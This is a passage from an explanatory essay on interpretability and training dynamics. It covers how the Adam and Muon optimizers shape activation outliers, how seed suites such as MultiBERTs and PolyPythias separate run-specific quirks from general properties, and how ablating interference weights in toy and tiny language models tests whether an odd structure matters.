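Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different optimizer, Muon. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to about 1 without changing the corresponding directions. If the residual stream is rotated, Muon's step rotates with it. As is common with Muon, they still used Adam for the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into vectors, so they added an adjustable matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any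 outliers that formed there. They also used a single normalization scale.

They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Average score on ten benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 11.4 |
| Muon alone | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 11.4 |
| Muon and one of the other changes | 66.69 | 41.8 | 11.2 |
| Muon and the other of the two | 703.23 | 40.0 | 12.3 |
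| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam for most of the weights made little difference until the other two sources of preferred axes were also removed. A longer run with all three changes, on one trillion tokens, also stayed free of outliers. Outliers make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. With 4-bit numbers, the model from the long run scored 35.7 on the benchmarks, while an Adam-trained model scored 26.5.

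The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* gives a rival account that puts more weight on attention. It describes a loop in which outlying weights produce outlying activations, which produce attention sinks. The loop may describe Adam-trained models well, but Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in their model without outliers, so sinks do not require outliers.

### A preference without a worse loss

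These outliers are not an optimization failure, because networks with them do not have a clearly higher loss than networks without them. The optimizer determines the axes because the loss does not, much as the initial weights determined which features shared a neuron in the earlier toy model. Training longer with Adam would probably strengthen the outliers rather than remove them.

Caples and Neuhaus conclude that the mathematical theory of transformers is sound but leaves out the training process. This is fair if the theory only describes what the architecture allows, but the theory was wrong as a prediction about the coordinates of transformers trained with Adam.

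The main risk in interpreting a model is assuming that large magnitudes are important. *S2D* (2026) treats the main directions in a network's weights as meaningful, but their extreme magnitudes as mostly products of the optimizer. A particular network may still depend on a magnitude that networks can generally do without, because its other weights have adapted to it. The retraining experiments show that training can avoid outliers, but not that deleting them from a finished model is safe.

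### Suites of repeated runs

Few researchers could repeat these experiments on a large language model, but some questions about seeds can be answered with models that others have already trained. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Each run took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

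On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues say chance and differences in the training setup may both be responsible. A researcher who studied only the original model could therefore have mistaken its peculiarities for properties of BERT models in general.

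To measure this uncertainty, they propose repeatedly drawing seeds and test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average result each time. The spread of these averages reflects both the limited number of runs and the limited test data. Testing one model on more examples reduces only the uncertainty from limited test data.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the idea to models that predict the next token. They added nine seeds at each of five sizes to an existing suite called Pythia, for a total of 50 runs. They compare it with earlier suites, including one of GPT-2 models and one of larger Llama-2 models that its developers have not released.

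| Suite | Runs | Parameters | Saved checkpoints during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size (BERT-Base) | 28 for each of five runs |
| GPT-2 suite | 10 | 124 million and 355 million | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 50 | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 154 per run |
| Llama-2 suite (unreleased) | 10 | 7 billion | 21 |

Most PolyPythias runs of the same size developed alike. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Their losses spiked during training, and their final accuracy was unusually far from that of the others. Someone with a single run of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying one like these, though with only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

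Models with similar accuracy also differed in their answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Agreement between runs from different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers.

Researchers can check an interpretability finding in the same way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identifies attention heads in the smallest Pythia model that may help it interpret ambiguous words. The study then repeats the analysis at all 154 checkpoints of the nine extra seeds to see whether such heads appear at similar times and in similar places.

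A suite can show that a structure is not peculiar to one seed, but it can't reveal a cause that all its runs share. All 25 MultiBERTs used Adam with the same learning rate, so outliers caused by Adam could appear in every one of them and be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. A suite can also miss rare outcomes. By the earlier restart formula, a structure that is missing from ten runs might still appear in as many as 26 percent of all runs.

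Public models from different developers differ in training method, but also in data and architecture, among other things. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, used a version of Muon. If Kimi K2 had fewer outliers than an Adam-trained model, its data or architecture might be the reason. If it had just as many, that would not rule out Adam as a cause, since Muon alone barely reduced outliers in the experiments by Park and colleagues.

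### Smaller models at several learning rates

Researchers can train smaller models to vary the settings that a suite holds fixed. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that lower learning rates reduced outliers across different models, as did optimizers that apply an Adam-like rule in rotated coordinates.

As with the toy models, researchers have to compare the losses in such a sweep as well as the structures. In language models, the differences in loss can be small. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes a sweep on a 130-million-parameter model trained with Muon for its matrices and Adam for the rest. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.0024 to 0.0008 raised the final loss from 3.296 to 3.309. With one run at each rate, a researcher could not tell whether the 0.013 difference came from the learning rate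 or the seed.

The result may not carry over to a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, and followed three measures of the representations through training. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is encouraging, but curves that mostly rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.

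The unstable runs occurred only at the largest of the five sizes, so a sweep of the smaller ones would have made the training recipe look safe. Experiments on small models may therefore miss failures that appear only at larger sizes. They can show that a training choice is able to produce an anomaly, but they can't prove that it did so in the large model.

### Checkpoints from a single run

When only one large run exists, saved checkpoints at least show when an anomaly appeared. If it formed during a spike in the loss, instability is a plausible cause. If it was still changing at the last checkpoint, training may have ended too early.

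Checkpoints can also reveal problems that the final scores do not explain. Van der Wal and colleagues computed simple statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The two unstable runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. This was of limited use as an early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

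A structure can stop changing without being at a minimum. In the PolyPythias runs, the representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and then changed less and less as the rate fell. The structure may have settled only because the updates had become tiny.

A training run may also go through stages that other runs skip. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows how a small model comes to treat different kinds of tokens, and compares four seeds at the same checkpoints. The four runs developed similarly overall, but a group of spacing tokens split away from the main body of tokens in only two of them.

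Researchers can also switch optimizers and resume training from a checkpoint. In the discussion under Caples and Neuhaus's post, one participant predicted that outliers would persist after a switch from Adam to SGD, because SGD treats all directions alike and does not tend to undo an existing preference. If so, their persistence would not show that they are useful. A worse result after the switch would also be ambiguous, since *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* describes a problem that arises when pretraining and fine-tuning use different optimizers.

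### Whether an odd structure lowers the loss

Another test, which needs no training, is to remove part of a network (ablation) and measure how the loss changes. Anthropic has used this to study interference weights, which connect features only because those features share dimensions.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the toy model of superposition, whose output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The entries of WᵀW can be read as virtual weights, each giving the effect of a feature's input on a feature's output. For the antipodal code W = [1, −1], WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The −1 entries are interference, because nothing in the task connects the two features.

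Suppose, as before, that each feature is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. We can then easily calculate the effect of removing one virtual weight.

| Virtual weight removed | Its value | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 |
| From feature 1 to output 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| From feature 2 to output 1 | −1 | 0.01 |

The two weights are equally large, but one is helpful and the other is harmful. The harmful weight isn't evidence of an optimization failure, because the real network has only two numbers in W, and no choice of them keeps the helpful weights and removes the harmful ones. Ablation demonstrates an optimization failure only when a change to the network's own weights can produce the same improvement.

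In a larger example with 100 features and 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds and compared their virtual weights. The weights the task required agreed between the networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. Comparing seeds is therefore a second way to identify interference, but the researchers found that it fails in some other setups, where both networks arrive at the same arrangement of features and their interference also agrees.

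They also built a toy model in which the required weights were less uniform, and there the real and interfering weights overlapped in size. They presented all of these results as preliminary and expressed low confidence in them. They also noted that "interference" can reasonably be defined by a weight's effect on the loss, as here, or by its distance from the value it would have in a network with no need to compress. These two measures do not always agree.

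Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For each weight, they measured its effectiveness (how much it changes the output probabilities) and its helpfulness (whether removing it raises or lowers the loss).

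One example is the direct connection from the token "IN" to the token "utions". It is the largest such weight from "IN" to any output, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. For a weight w that adds to the score of a wrong next token, to which the model gives probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

This is negative whenever w is positive, so the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only make the predictions worse. The effect is small because other parts of the network keep p small. If w = 3 and p is one in a million, the loss would change by only about a millionth.

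Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, a little under half were helpful on average, but their total benefit was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Effectiveness predicted whether a weight was helpful better than magnitude did. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though moderately effective weights were a mix of both kinds. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 percent were still about 50 million weights, far more than the original network had.

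A connection's large size is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. A researcher who finds a large connection that contradicts a framework should measure its effect on the loss before treating it as a counterexample. If removing it has no effect, the connection may be interference or a backup for something else, so researchers should also remove related parts together. If removing it raises the loss, this network relies on it, but another network with an equally low loss may not.

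The method also takes a lot of compute. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and Turner and colleagues used up to a billion tokens to estimate its average effect. A model with ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections between pairs of them, so researchers can test only a small selection or rely on estimates that need less compute.

Turner and colleagues studied one trained network, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Some of the harmful weights may therefore result from incomplete training rather than being a lasting effect of compression. The model is small enough that training it for longer from several seeds and measuring the same weights again could settle this.
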